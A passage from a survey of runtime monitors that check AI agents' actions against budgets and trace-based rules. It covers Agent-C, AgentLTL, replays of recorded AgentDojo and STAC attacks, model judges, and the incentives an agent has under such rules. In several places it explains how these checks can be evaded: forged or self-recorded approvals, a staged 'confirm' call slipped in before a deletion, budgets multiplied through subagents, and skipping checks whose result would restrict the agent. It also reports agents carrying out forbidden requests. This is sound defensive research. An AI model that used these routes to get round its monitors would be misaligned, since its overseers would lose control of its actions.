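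*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) spreads the budget over time. A monitor limits the cost of the next action to the remaining budget divided by the number of remaining steps. It lowers this limit when traffic is dense or changing quickly, and replaces any action that exceeds the limit with a safer one. With a budget of 10 for ten steps, the office agent's first action could cost at most 1, so it couldn't send an outside email. The agent would gain permissions by waiting, because the limit would rise to 2 after five zero-cost steps, enough for an email, and to 5 after eight, enough for a deletion.

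While the monitor is working, an agent that uses exactly its limit has the same limit at the next step, and one that uses less has a higher limit. Only the traffic adjustment or an action whose cost exceeds the limit can lower it. This contradicts Tomashevskiy's description of the limit as tightening when the agent uses some of it. In four simulated driving environments, the monitor cut the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The comparison was with the same driving policy without a monitor, so it doesn't separate the budget's effect from that of any filter on dangerous manoeuvres. The guarantee assumes that a fallback action within the limit always exists.

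Some agents have no final step at which to total their costs. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, study limits on the long-run average cost per step. They add the accumulated violation to the state, and a step whose cost is below the limit reduces it. Their penalty grows with the violation, but its effect on any single step is bounded, unlike the infinite penalty in Sauté RL. They prove that after T steps of learning the total violation is at most of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, that could mean 100 units after 10,000 steps and 1,000 units after a million. The average violation per step shrinks towards zero, but the total can keep growing. This guarantee is reasonable for delays on a wireless network, one of their examples, but not for deleted files.

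### Planning under a budget

Checking a budget takes one subtraction and one comparison, but finding the best way to use it can be very hard. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard, even with one state, two actions and fixed costs. No known method solves every large case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

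The proof uses the knapsack problem, in which the task is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. At each step the agent can take an item, gaining its value and adding its weight to the bag, or leave it. The best policy therefore picks the most valuable set that fits. An office agent with a long list of useful actions at different prices has the same problem.

Finding even one policy that satisfies two or more budgets can be NP-hard, for example when one budget caps total cost and another sets a minimum, such as a required amount of finished work. The problem doesn't arise if costs are never negative and the agent is always allowed to do nothing, because doing nothing then satisfies every budget.

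The difficulty of planning depends largely on how many different cost totals the agent can reach. If costs are whole numbers and the budget B is 10, there are at most 11 totals, and an ordinary planning algorithm can consider each one. If costs have many decimal places, the number of totals may double with every step. In McMahan and Zhu's tests on knapsack problems with random costs, the exact method already took about a minute for 15 steps.

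A faster approximation rounds each cost down to a multiple of a small unit ℓ. Over H steps the rounding error is at most Hℓ, so with ℓ = ε/H the total exceeds the budget by at most ε. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy that stays within the budget. With an allowed excess of 10%, this method planned 100 steps in about two seconds. It remains efficient only if no single cost is vastly larger than the budget.

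If no excess is acceptable, the agent can plan with a budget of B − ε, so that overspending by up to ε still leaves it within B. The guarantee on reward is then weaker, because it is relative to the best policy for the smaller budget. The difference can be large. For example, the office agent can delete two files with a budget of 10 but only one with a budget of 9.9.

### Several agents spending at once

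Suppose two agents share the budget, 6 remains, and both propose a deletion. The monitor checks the first proposal against the remaining 6 and allows it. Before recording that deletion, it checks the second proposal against the same 6 and allows that too, which brings total spending to 14. If ten agents did this at once, the total would be 54, even though every check was correct given the record at the time.

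The monitor can prevent this by reserving the amount an action will use before it starts. It has to check the budget and subtract that amount in one step that no other request can interrupt. The first deletion then reserves 5, which leaves 1, and the monitor refuses the second. Zhang's PunkGo kernel reserves energy in a similar way. LogAct's one-at-a-time rule avoids the problem only within a single agent's log, so a budget shared between agents would still need a common place for reservations.

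Sometimes the cost of an action isn't known beforehand. For example, a program might send one to three outside emails, depending on what it finds. The monitor should then reserve the largest possible cost, 6, and release whatever the program doesn't use. If the program crashes and nobody knows how many emails it sent, the monitor should keep the full reservation. The agent may lose some permissions it should have had, but it can't exceed its budget.

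### When a budget is a tightening rule

The office agent's budget is a tightening rule. If h ≤ h′ and no cost is negative, then C(h) ≤ C(h′), so the agent has at least as much of its budget left after h as after h′. Any action that fits within the remaining budget after h′ would therefore also have fit after h.

This argument holds only if the limit stays fixed, prices never fall, and past costs are not discounted. There can also be no refunds, even for actions the agent has since undone. Releasing an unused reservation also enlarges the permitted set, although total spending stays within B. For a strictly tightening rule, the monitor would have to treat every reservation as spent.

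Missing and false entries distort a budget in the same directions as they distort labels. An attacker could also use up the budget by tricking the agent into sending five pointless outside emails.

Osogami's cap on autonomous actions is also a budget, with a price of 1 for every action and a refill at each human intervention.

### Setting the prices

The theorems take the costs as given. In a physical task, an instrument can often measure the cost, such as fuel used or the distance to the nearest car, but no instrument measures the harm done by an email. When the employer assigns a cost of 2 to an outside email and 5 to a deletion, it is judging five emails to be as bad as two deletions, regardless of what the emails contain or which files are deleted.

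A budget of 10 therefore allows the agent to delete any two files, including the firm's accounts. The employer can prevent that by setting the cost of deleting the accounts at 11, which amounts to a ban. The employer could also have a person or a language model set each action's cost based on its contents. That would be more accurate, but text in the agent's messages might influence a model that reads them, and the agent should not be able to influence the costs of its own actions. Tomashevskiy's guarantee likewise depends on an accurate estimate of each action's cost.

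#### Harm that doesn't add up

A budget treats the total harm of several actions as the sum of their separate harms. If the office agent deletes a contract and then its only backup, each deletion adds 5 and the pair stays within the budget, but the second deletion does far more damage than the first. If the agent sends a client the same newsletter twice, the budget overcounts the harm, because the second copy reveals nothing new but still adds 2.

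The employer could let an action's price depend on the record, for example by charging 11 for deleting the last remaining copy of a file. The rule is still tightening as long as prices can only rise. But the monitor then has to track which copies still exist as well as the remaining budget. The employer also has to foresee which combinations of actions are dangerous, which a simple total was supposed to make unnecessary.

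#### Actions that cost nothing

If reading public files uses none of the budget, the agent can read a million of them. Together those files might reveal something that no single file does, or the requests might overload a server. Counting every action as at least 0.01 limits this, because a budget of 10 then allows at most 1,000 actions in total.

Rounding can keep small costs from counting toward a budget. McMahan and Zhu's approximation rounds costs down, so an action that costs less than the rounding unit ℓ counts as zero, however often the agent repeats it. They keep the error small by choosing ℓ to suit a known number of steps. A monitor for an agent that runs indefinitely has no such number, so it should round up.

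#### Agents with fresh budgets

When an agent creates other agents, the monitor has to subtract each new agent's budget from the creator's, or charge all the agents' actions to one shared budget. Otherwise, an agent with a budget of 10 that creates five more agents, each with its own budget of 10, controls a total of 60. Capping each new agent's budget at what its creator has left still lets the total grow. If the creator has 6 left and gives 6 to each of three new agents, the group can spend 24. The monitor also has to carry the remaining budget over to new sessions, which would otherwise restore the full amount.

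### Tasks cut off halfway

A budget can also cause harm by running out partway through a task. Suppose the office agent has 6 left in its budget and is moving a client's file. Copying the file to a new location uses none of the budget, and deleting the original uses 5. The agent then needs 2 to email the client the new address but has only 1 left, so the client can't find the file even though the agent stayed within its budget.

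The monitor could prevent this by looking ahead. Castellano and colleagues define an action's minimal budget as the smallest amount that lets the agent take the action and still be certain of staying within its limit until the run ends. Working backwards, they take each possible next state and add any damage that reaching it could cause to the minimal budget of the best action available there. The largest of these sums is the first action's minimal budget. In the client's file example, the employer would count the run as finished only when the client knows the new address. Deleting the original would then require 7, so the monitor would refuse the deletion with 6 left, while the original still exists.

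This calculation requires knowing which outcomes can follow each action. That is realistic for a small simulated task but much less so for an agent that works with other people's files and replies. A cruder method is to have the agent list a task's steps before it begins and reserve enough of the budget for all of them. If the task needs more than was reserved, the agent will still stop partway unless a person approves the extra amount. Allowing such approval adds an enabling rule to the budget.

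## Checking language-model agents against their own action traces

Labels and budgets both assume that the monitor can recognise a deletion or an outside email when the agent proposes one. But a language-model agent only generates a tool call, with a name and arguments, and somebody has to connect that call to the terms of the rule. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this on retail, travel, banking and office tasks.

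### Policies on paths

The most general form of such a check is Kaptein and colleagues' function π(g, h, a, Σ), which gives the probability that a proposed action a by agent g breaks a policy, given the record h and facts Σ about the whole organisation. In one of their examples, every file has a sensitivity level, and the score for a message sent outside the organisation is the highest level the agent has read divided by the highest possible level. If the deal file has level 3 out of a maximum of 4, the office agent's next outside email scores 0.75.

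A fixed list of permissions is again the special case that ignores the record, with π equal to 0 for types of action on the list and 1 for all others. An employer can also use prompting, such as writing "never email outsiders after reading the deal file" into the agent's instructions. This makes such an email less likely, but no component scores the proposed email, so nothing stops it if the model proposes it anyway. Kaptein and colleagues call prompting a special case in their abstract, but in the body of the paper they conclude that it isn't a case of π, which is the better reading.

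When several policies apply, they combine the scores as

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ).

The value v is the probability that an action violates at least one policy, if the violations are independent. If twenty policies each give an action a score of 0.05, v is 0.64, so the system may block the action even though no single score is high. If all twenty scores depend on the same feature of the action, the violations aren't independent, and v overstates the risk. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new policies in a mode that only logs their scores before letting them block actions.

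They report no experiments. Their example system comes from Kyvvu, a company that two of the three belong to, and it treats the scores as severity ratings. Turning the scores into real probabilities would require many traces in which people had marked the violations, and no large enough collection of these exists yet.

### How Agent-C checks a call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*) built and tested Agent-C, a monitor that approves or rejects each tool call before it runs. In one of their examples, a shop's customer-service agent must identify a customer before looking up an order.

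The trace has one entry for each tool call. Each entry contains the tool's name, inputs and output, along with selected facts that Agent-C reads from the shop's database just before the call.

A developer writes the rules in a small language with terms such as "Before" and "After". Under one rule, the agent may open an order only if it has already called the tool that finds a customer by email, and that call returned a real customer who owns the order.

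Agent-C then translates the rule into first-order logic, which can make statements about all steps or some step of a trace:

Every step that opens an order comes after a step that looked up a customer who owns that order.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C appends it to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Z3 looks for a continuation of the trace that satisfies every rule. If the agent tries to open an order without having looked up the customer, no continuation works, because the rules require the lookup to come first. Agent-C runs the call only if Z3 finds a continuation, so it also blocks any call that Z3 can't settle within its two-minute limit.

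An "After" rule requires one action to follow another, such as closing every file the agent opens. Agent-C lets the agent open a file, because the agent can still close it later. It checks again when the agent tries to finish and signals an error if a file is still open. It can't make the agent close the file, a limit that applies to any requirement about future actions.

After rejecting a call, Agent-C has the model generate another. With an open-weight model, it can discard only the rejected call and continue generating. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt those models again from the beginning. If the model keeps failing, Agent-C adds an error message to the model's context before the next step. On retail tasks with the small open model Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 42.1% of tasks within the rules when Agent-C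 discarded only the rejected call, and 36.5% when it prompted the model again.

Some rules depend on facts that the trace may not contain. For example, the shop gives refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card, but the agent may never have looked up how the customer paid, so the rule queries the database directly. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other program changes the database in the meantime.

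### Results on retail and airline tasks

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays a customer with a request. They added 17 adversarial tasks to each group, in which the customer wants something that the policy forbids, such as details of another person's order. They ran all the tasks three times.

Over all 199 tasks, conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Kamath and colleagues report that utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule, rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Averaging their separate retail and airline results, weighted by the number of tasks, gives lower figures, with a rise from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and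 from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5, but utility still rose in every group.

| Ordinary tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

A run that reaches the customer's goal by breaking a rule counts as a failure, so part of the rise in utility may come from runs in which the agent had previously done this.

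The adversarial tasks considerably lowered Claude's overall conformance. Without Agent-C, it followed the rules in 4 of the 17 adversarial retail tasks and carried out the forbidden request in 5. In one, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account, and Claude tried to issue it even though its prompt contained the refund policy. With Agent-C, no model carried out a forbidden request.

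The checks take time. With the open model Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without any monitor.

### What 100% conformance means

All five models that Kamath and colleagues tested reached 100% compliance, which is close to what the design guarantees. They prove that if the trace complies so far and Agent-C releases a call, the longer trace also complies. The result confirms that the software works as proved, but it doesn't test whether the formal rules match the shop's policy, which Kamath and colleagues translated from an English document. If they had left out the sentence about refunds, an agent could have sent every refund to the wrong account and still scored 100%. In *SARC*, a proposal for compiling regulations into checks on agents, Besanson (2026) also warns that if the rules miss a class of harmful actions, the system is auditable against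 the wrong specification.

The figure also depends on a correct record. Some policies require the customer to confirm a change before the agent makes it, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, "action_confirmed", which only records in the trace that the customer agreed. The agent calls this tool itself, so the entry shows only that the agent reported an approval. A model that misread a hesitant answer could create the same entry. The equivalent for the office agent would be letting it record the manager's approval of deletions itself.

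The rules apply only to tool calls, not to the agent's messages to the customer, so an agent that had properly opened an order could still describe it wrongly.

Language models may reduce the work of writing the rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate them from the English policy, and Qwen3-8B achieved the same conformance and utility on retail tasks with these rules as with the handwritten ones. The generated rules tended to include redundant checks. This was a single test with one agent model, and someone would still have to compare the generated rules with the policy.

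### AgentLTL and partial compliance

Agent-C's results count a trace as either compliant or not. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, give each rule a weight and compute a score:

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules).

Elkoussy and Perez use the same weighted rules to score finished traces, to check calls before they run, and to train a model. If an agent has three rules with weights 5, 3 and 2 and breaks only the last one, it scores 0.8, because the rules it followed carry 8 of the 10 points of weight. Before a call runs, the monitor checks only the rules that the call could permanently break. It leaves requirements such as "cite every source you searched" until the trace is finished, because the agent can still meet them later.

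They built a benchmark from 12 patterns of work, such as looping over a list or choosing a branch according to an earlier result. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like "tool_a", so a model can't guess the procedure from a tool's name. The correct traces contain between 2 and 50 calls. Seven models did 360 runs each under three arrangements:

- With no monitor, Elkoussy and Perez scored the trace afterwards.
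- With "block-and-warn", the monitor stopped a violating call and warned the model, but let the call through if the model repeated it unchanged.
- With "soft-block", the monitor ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | No monitor | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
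| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn raised the average score of five models, with the largest gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It can't guarantee compliance, because an agent can get a blocked call through by repeating it, but models rarely did this. Soft-block gave three models their lowest score (Elkoussy and Perez count four, but their figures show three). The score also penalises missing steps, so an agent that the monitor stops early loses points for the steps it didn't reach. In a real workflow, stopping halfway could also leave data inconsistent, as running out of budget can.

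Models most often broke the rules on the order of tool calls. Without a monitor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right final answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order. Checking only its answers would not have revealed this. The tools were harmless, though, so these results don't show how often a wrong order would cause damage.

#### Training on the score

A partial score is useful for training because a model gets credit for following some of the rules before it can follow all of them. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 300 tasks. The compliance score made up half of the reward, and correct answers and similarity to a reference trace made up a quarter each.

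On 39 tasks with patterns that were not in the training data, the average compliance score rose from 0.628 to 0.803 and the share of correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. On another 39 tasks with familiar patterns but new tool names, compliance rose from 0.647 to 0.772 and correct answers from 23.1% to 61.5%. This suggests that the model learned something about procedures and not just particular tool names. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the compliance score, because the reward also included the correct answer and the reference trace. The model still solved none of the tasks with one pattern, which combined nested loops with branches.

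The trained model broke fewer rules but still broke some, so training can't replace a monitor where a single violation matters. Training could still reduce the number of calls the monitor has to reject.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Kamath and colleagues, like Elkoussy and Perez, built test environments that record the information their rules need. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined how well trace rules work on records that other researchers had published, without running any agents themselves. They converted the published traces into a form that MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal-logic rules, could read, and counted how often the traces broke the rules.

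Most of the study's AgentDojo analysis uses runs by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Of these runs, 6,680 included an attack, which succeeded in 1,931 of them, and another 123 were benign. The study also uses 483 recorded attacks from STAC, a benchmark in which a series of harmless-looking tool calls leads to a harmful last step.

Each of the five general rules forbids the agent from taking a risky action unless the trace contains an earlier approval. The risky actions are deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and operating devices or changing settings.

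| Recorded runs | Runs in which a rule was broken | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, benign runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC, attacks | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |

Two other monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same number of STAC attacks as MonPoly, so errors in evaluating the formulas are unlikely to explain the results.

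The rules detect most successful attacks, but their false alarms would make them hard to use. Suppose 10 of an agent's next 1,000 runs contain a successful attack. At these rates the monitor would flag about 7 of them, along with about 290 of the 990 benign runs, so roughly 1 flag in 42 would mark an attack. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules can help people choose which runs to review but shouldn't block actions. The rules did worst on banking tasks, where they flagged 79.2% of benign runs along with 97.4% of successful attacks, because users often do want to pay someone.

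In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the agent broke a rule before the final harmful call, so a live monitor would have had a chance to intervene. In another 17.7%, the final harmful call was the first to break a rule.

#### From tool names to the terms of a rule

Kekatos and colleagues classified tool calls by searching the tools' names for keywords. A call counts as destructive if the tool's name contains "delete" or "cancel", and as an approval if it contains "confirm" or "authorize".

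One STAC attack consists of four calls: search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. The conversion drops the first two because they match no class. It records the third as an approval and the fourth as a destructive action. MonPoly reports no violation because the approval comes before the deletion.

All the STAC traces are attacks, so this is a missed detection. The rule worked as written, but the trace contains only a tool's name, not whether a person agreed to anything. The conversion also discards the arguments, so an approval to delete one file would permit deleting another. It would even permit a payment, because the general rules accept any approval for any risky action.

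Keywords can also misclassify tools in less obvious ways. In an early version, the approval keyword "ack" matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack, and tools that only read data counted as approvals or payments. Correcting these errors raised AgentDojo detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the false-alarm rate from 31.7% to 29.3%. Kekatos and colleagues then classified 54 tool names by hand, and the keywords gave exactly the same result for 47 of them. Under four different classifications, AgentDojo detection ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and the false-alarm rate from 26.0% to 43.9%. A firm that controls its own tools could avoid much of this by assigning each tool a class during installation.

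#### Traces without approvals

None of the AgentDojo traces contains an approval, so the rule's exception for actions with an earlier approval never applies, and the rule flags every risky action. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a plain list of keywords would give the same results. The 70.1% therefore measures how well the type of action predicts an attack, not how much the history helps.

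A better parser can't recover the approvals, because the user in AgentDojo writes a single message at the start and can't answer a proposal. STAC allows several messages, but the user gave permission before the harmful step in only 3 of 483 traces. In τ-bench, the benchmark used to test Agent-C, the policy requires the agent to ask before changing anything, and the user gave permission before a change in 1,039 of 1,980 recorded traces. Those traces contain no labelled attacks, so they can't be used to measure detection.

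For AgentDojo's banking tasks, where some history was available, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the rule "no payment without approval" with a rule against paying anyone who hadn't appeared in the account's earlier data. Detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%, but false alarms fell from 11 to 6 of 25 benign runs. With so few runs, the drop in false alarms could be due to chance, so they repeated the comparison on 700 benign banking runs by many models. The new rule removed 75 false alarms and could not add any, because it flags only payments that the old rule also flagged.

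False entries in the record can make a rule of this kind give the wrong result. Kekatos and colleagues stopped the forgeries they tested, with no loss of detection, by trusting information only when it was returned by a lookup the agent had made.

#### Twelve fields for a usable trace

Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for every event. The right-hand column gives examples for the office agent.

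| Fields | A rule that would need them |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | An approval expires after 24 hours |
| Actor, tool, action | Only a manager can approve a deletion |
| Object, recipient | An approval covers only the file or person it names |
| Source, trust domain | An address is trusted only if it came from the firm's own directory |
| Approval identifier | Each deletion needs its own approval |
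| Session identifier | A contact is trusted only if it was known before the session began |
| State before, state after | The agent may not delete the last copy of a file |

The three benchmarks that Kekatos and colleagues examined usually record the tool and the action, and sometimes the object or recipient. None has real timestamps, so the researchers had to invent logs to test rules about elapsed time. MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after the user's consent and flagged one 48 hours after it. This shows that MonPoly can apply such a rule, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would break it.

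Users can't approve anything in a benchmark like AgentDojo, so an approval field would stay empty. A useful benchmark would combine τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's labelled attacks.

### Monitoring at OpenAI

Developers have begun to monitor sequences of actions in their own systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The company paused access to the model after observing failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. Before restoring limited access, it built new evaluations from those failures, worked on the model's alignment over long tasks, added monitoring of whole trajectories, and gave users more visibility and control.

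OpenAI's argument is similar to Kaptein and colleagues'. Ordinary controls block forbidden actions or ask the user to approve sensitive ones, but OpenAI argues that this isn't enough when a model acts on its own for days and the purpose of a step is clear only from the steps around it. The episode supports the need to monitor steps together, but it doesn't show how well such monitoring works, because OpenAI made several changes before restoring access and any improvement could have come from the other changes.

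### Fixed rules and model judges

Instead of writing formal rules, a developer can have a second language model read the trace and decide whether the next action is acceptable. Kamath and colleagues included such a judge in their tests. DynaGuard is a model with 8 billion parameters, and they gave it the shop's policy in English. They also tested AgentSpec, another system with fixed rules. On retail tasks with Qwen3-32B as the agent, the results were:

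| Monitor | Conformance, ordinary tasks | Utility, ordinary tasks | Forbidden requests carried out, adversarial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |

The judge doubled conformance, but it also blocked so much legitimate work that the agent completed fewer tasks than with no monitor. It also missed plain violations. For example, when a test customer asked to return a camera, DynaGuard let the agent open the order and reveal its details without the identity check that the policy required. Results from a judge of this size are weak evidence about how well the strongest current models could do as judges. The differences in the last column are also uncertain because there were only 17 adversarial tasks.

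A judge's main advantage is that it can consider meaning. For example, it could read the office agent's note to the caterer and allow it, which the email ban can't do. Kekatos and colleagues tested their own rules on R-Judge, a collection of agent records labelled safe or unsafe. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, so they barely distinguished the two. In most of the unsafe records, the harm was in the content, such as misinformation or bad advice, and wasn't visible in the sequence of actions.

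A fixed rule always gives the same verdict on the same record, and researchers can prove what it will never allow. They have no such proof for a language-model judge, whose verdict may change from one run to the next. Persuasive text in the trace may also influence the judge, as it may influence LogAct's language-model voters, but it can't sway a fixed rule. However, a fixed rule misses any violation that its author didn't foresee or that the record doesn't show.

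Elkoussy and Perez compared the two methods on agents' answers about where certain functions were defined in 16 software projects. A fixed rule checked whether every name, file path and number in the answer had appeared in the output of a tool. A judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the trace and decided whether it supported every claim in the answer. The two agreed on 77.6% of answers, but the rule accepted 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%, so unrelated verdicts would agree about 75% of the time by chance.

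An agent that refuses to answer mentions no names, so the rule mistakenly accepts the refusal as fully supported. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the judge treated passing the rule's test as necessary but not sufficient. Their figures don't fit this well, because they imply that the rule rejected about three-fifths of the answers the judge accepted. Without human verdicts on the same answers, the comparison can't show which method was right more often.

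The two methods can also work together. Kaptein and colleagues treat a call to a judge as another step in the trace, so a fixed rule can use the judge's verdict. For example, a judge could label each draft email according to whether it contains the terms of the deal. Once the agent has read the deal file, the rule could block any outside email that isn't labelled free of those terms. The caterer would still get the note, and the rule would stay deterministic. But if the judge wrongly labelled a draft as free of the terms, the rule would allow it to be sent.

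## How a goal-seeking agent plans under a record-based constraint

A monitor only accepts or rejects the actions an agent proposes, but an agent that can predict those decisions will take into account how its early actions affect what it is allowed to do later. The resulting plan may comply with a rule and still defeat the rule's purpose.

### Planning with the record in the state

Suppose the office agent has two tasks. Emailing the caterer is worth 1 and summarising the deal file is worth 3. Under the email ban, it can do both only if it emails first, for a total value of 4 instead of 3.

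To find the better plan, the agent has to treat the record as part of its state, as it would with a remaining budget. Let V(s, h) be the highest total reward it can still expect in situation s with record h. Then

V(s, h) = max over a ∈ P(h) of E[r + V(s′, h′)],

where r is the reward for action a, and s′ and h′ are the situation and record that follow. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, trains agents on similar pairs, in which the second part is whatever the rule still requires.

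A plan made this way is consistent over time. The pair (s, h) contains everything that affects later rewards and permissions, so an agent that recalculates partway through has no reason to change its plan. Some impact penalties lack this property.

A consistent plan isn't necessarily the one the employer wanted, but this one is harmless. The agent answers the caterer before reading the deal file, so its email can't reveal the terms. The main drawback is delay, because an agent that expects more questions from outsiders may put off reading the file until the evening.

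### Skipping the backup

Now suppose the firm forbids the agent from deleting a file after a failed backup, to keep it from destroying the only copy. Deleting the file is worth 5, a backup is worth nothing in itself, and 20% of backups fail. The agent expects 0.8 × 5 = 4 if it backs up first and 5 if it deletes the file immediately, so it skips the backup. It never breaks the rule, but none of the files it deletes has a backup.

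The enabling rule "delete only after a successful backup" removes this incentive. Skipping the backup now yields 0 and backing up yields 4. If the agent may retry a failed backup once, and failures are independent, backing up yields an expected 0.96 × 5 = 4.8. A retry is useless under the original rule, which permanently forbids deletion after the first failure.

The email ban doesn't have this problem because reading the deal file creates the risk of a leak. A failed backup only reveals an existing risk, since the file already had no second copy. A rule that tightens after bad news gives an agent a reason to avoid finding out. For example, if a firm bans payments after a fraud warning, the agent does better by paying an invoice before running the fraud check.

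A compliance rate can't reveal this behaviour. Bacchiani illustrates the problem with FrozenLake, a small grid in which an agent must reach a goal without entering a hole. Under an added rule, an agent that enters an activation square must later visit a reset square. One eight-move path visits both squares and another avoids the activation square. Both comply fully and earn the same reward. Bacchiani therefore measures the share of compliant runs in which part of a rule made no difference to compliance. For the rule on failed backups, that share is 100% if the agent always skips the backup. It is 80% if the agent always backs up first, because the ban on deletion matters only when the backup fails.

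An enabling rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will perform the check, because the agent can also give up the action that requires it. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a delivery drone that may fly over a playground only if it visits a checkpoint that inspects its cargo. A policy that avoids the playground has an expected value of just under 120, while one that visits the checkpoint has a value below 40, so the drone does better by never using the permission. This is safe, since no uninspected cargo crosses the playground. Similarly, an office agent could leave old files in place rather than perform the check required to delete them.

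### Reordering, avoidance and uncovered routes

A record-based rule can give an agent a reason to reorder its actions, to avoid actions whose entries would restrict it later, or to act through means the record doesn't cover.

A symmetric rule, like the one Edjlali and colleagues proposed for downloaded programs, removes the benefit of reordering. The office version would also bar the agent from the deal file once it had emailed an outsider, so the agent could earn 3 or 1 but never 4. The firm might want this if an early email could do harm later. For example, the agent could email an outsider a link to a shared folder and then save its summary of the deal there. But under this rule the agent couldn't both email the caterer and work on the deal. When order matters, as with backups and fraud checks, an enabling rule can require the backup or check to come first.

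Enabling rules also weaken avoidance, because a missing entry is then as restrictive as a bad one. The monitor could also run the backup itself, so that the agent can't choose whether the entry exists. An employer should be pleased if the agent leaves the deal file closed when it doesn't need it, but avoidance does harm when the entries come from tests, error reports or requests for approval. In Zhang's PunkGo kernel, for example, a refused request uses up some of the agent's energy, which gives it a reason to prefer actions that need no approval.

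But under enabling rules, an agent benefits from producing the required entries with as little effort as possible. If any successful backup unlocks deletion, the agent can back up an empty file. The entry therefore has to name the file, and the monitor should check that the copy opens. Under Osogami's cap on autonomous actions, an agent could regain its full allowance by asking a person a trivial question, if the answer counts as an intervention.

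The rule can use only what the record contains, so changing the permitted sets alone can't close a route that the record doesn't cover. An agent that maximises reward has a reason to pack many operations into one log entry or to delegate work to an agent with a separate record. Complete mediation, shared records, and rules that count effects instead of tool calls all weaken this incentive. A firm can also block all unclassified tools, though this stops some legitimate work.

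### Learning while someone overrides the agent

The agent discussed so far knows the rule and calculates its best response. Many agents instead learn by trial and error, so their response to a monitor depends on their learning algorithm. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied this dependence in the case where a human operator sometimes takes control of the agent.

In one example, a warehouse robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot learns from these interruptions as though they were part of its job, it has more reason to stay indoors, even though the employer prefers it to fetch boxes.

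An interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with another one. After history h, this happens with probability θₜ I(h), where I(h) is between 0 and 1 and can depend on the whole history, and θₜ is an upper limit that rises towards 1 over time. A monitor that replaces forbidden actions fits this description. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if there were no further interruptions.

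An agent that fully accounts for interruptions can fail this test. In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, future rewards lose half their value with each step. The agent can stay in a state where it is never interrupted and always earns 0.9, for a total value of 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. It can also earn 1 and move to a second state, where it would keep earning 1 if left alone, for a total of 2. But an interruption in the second state forces an action that earns nothing. If interruptions occur there at least half the time, the second plan is worth no more than 1.75, so the agent stays in the first state.

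Q-learning, a standard algorithm, avoids this problem. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state, and after each step it moves that estimate towards

r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

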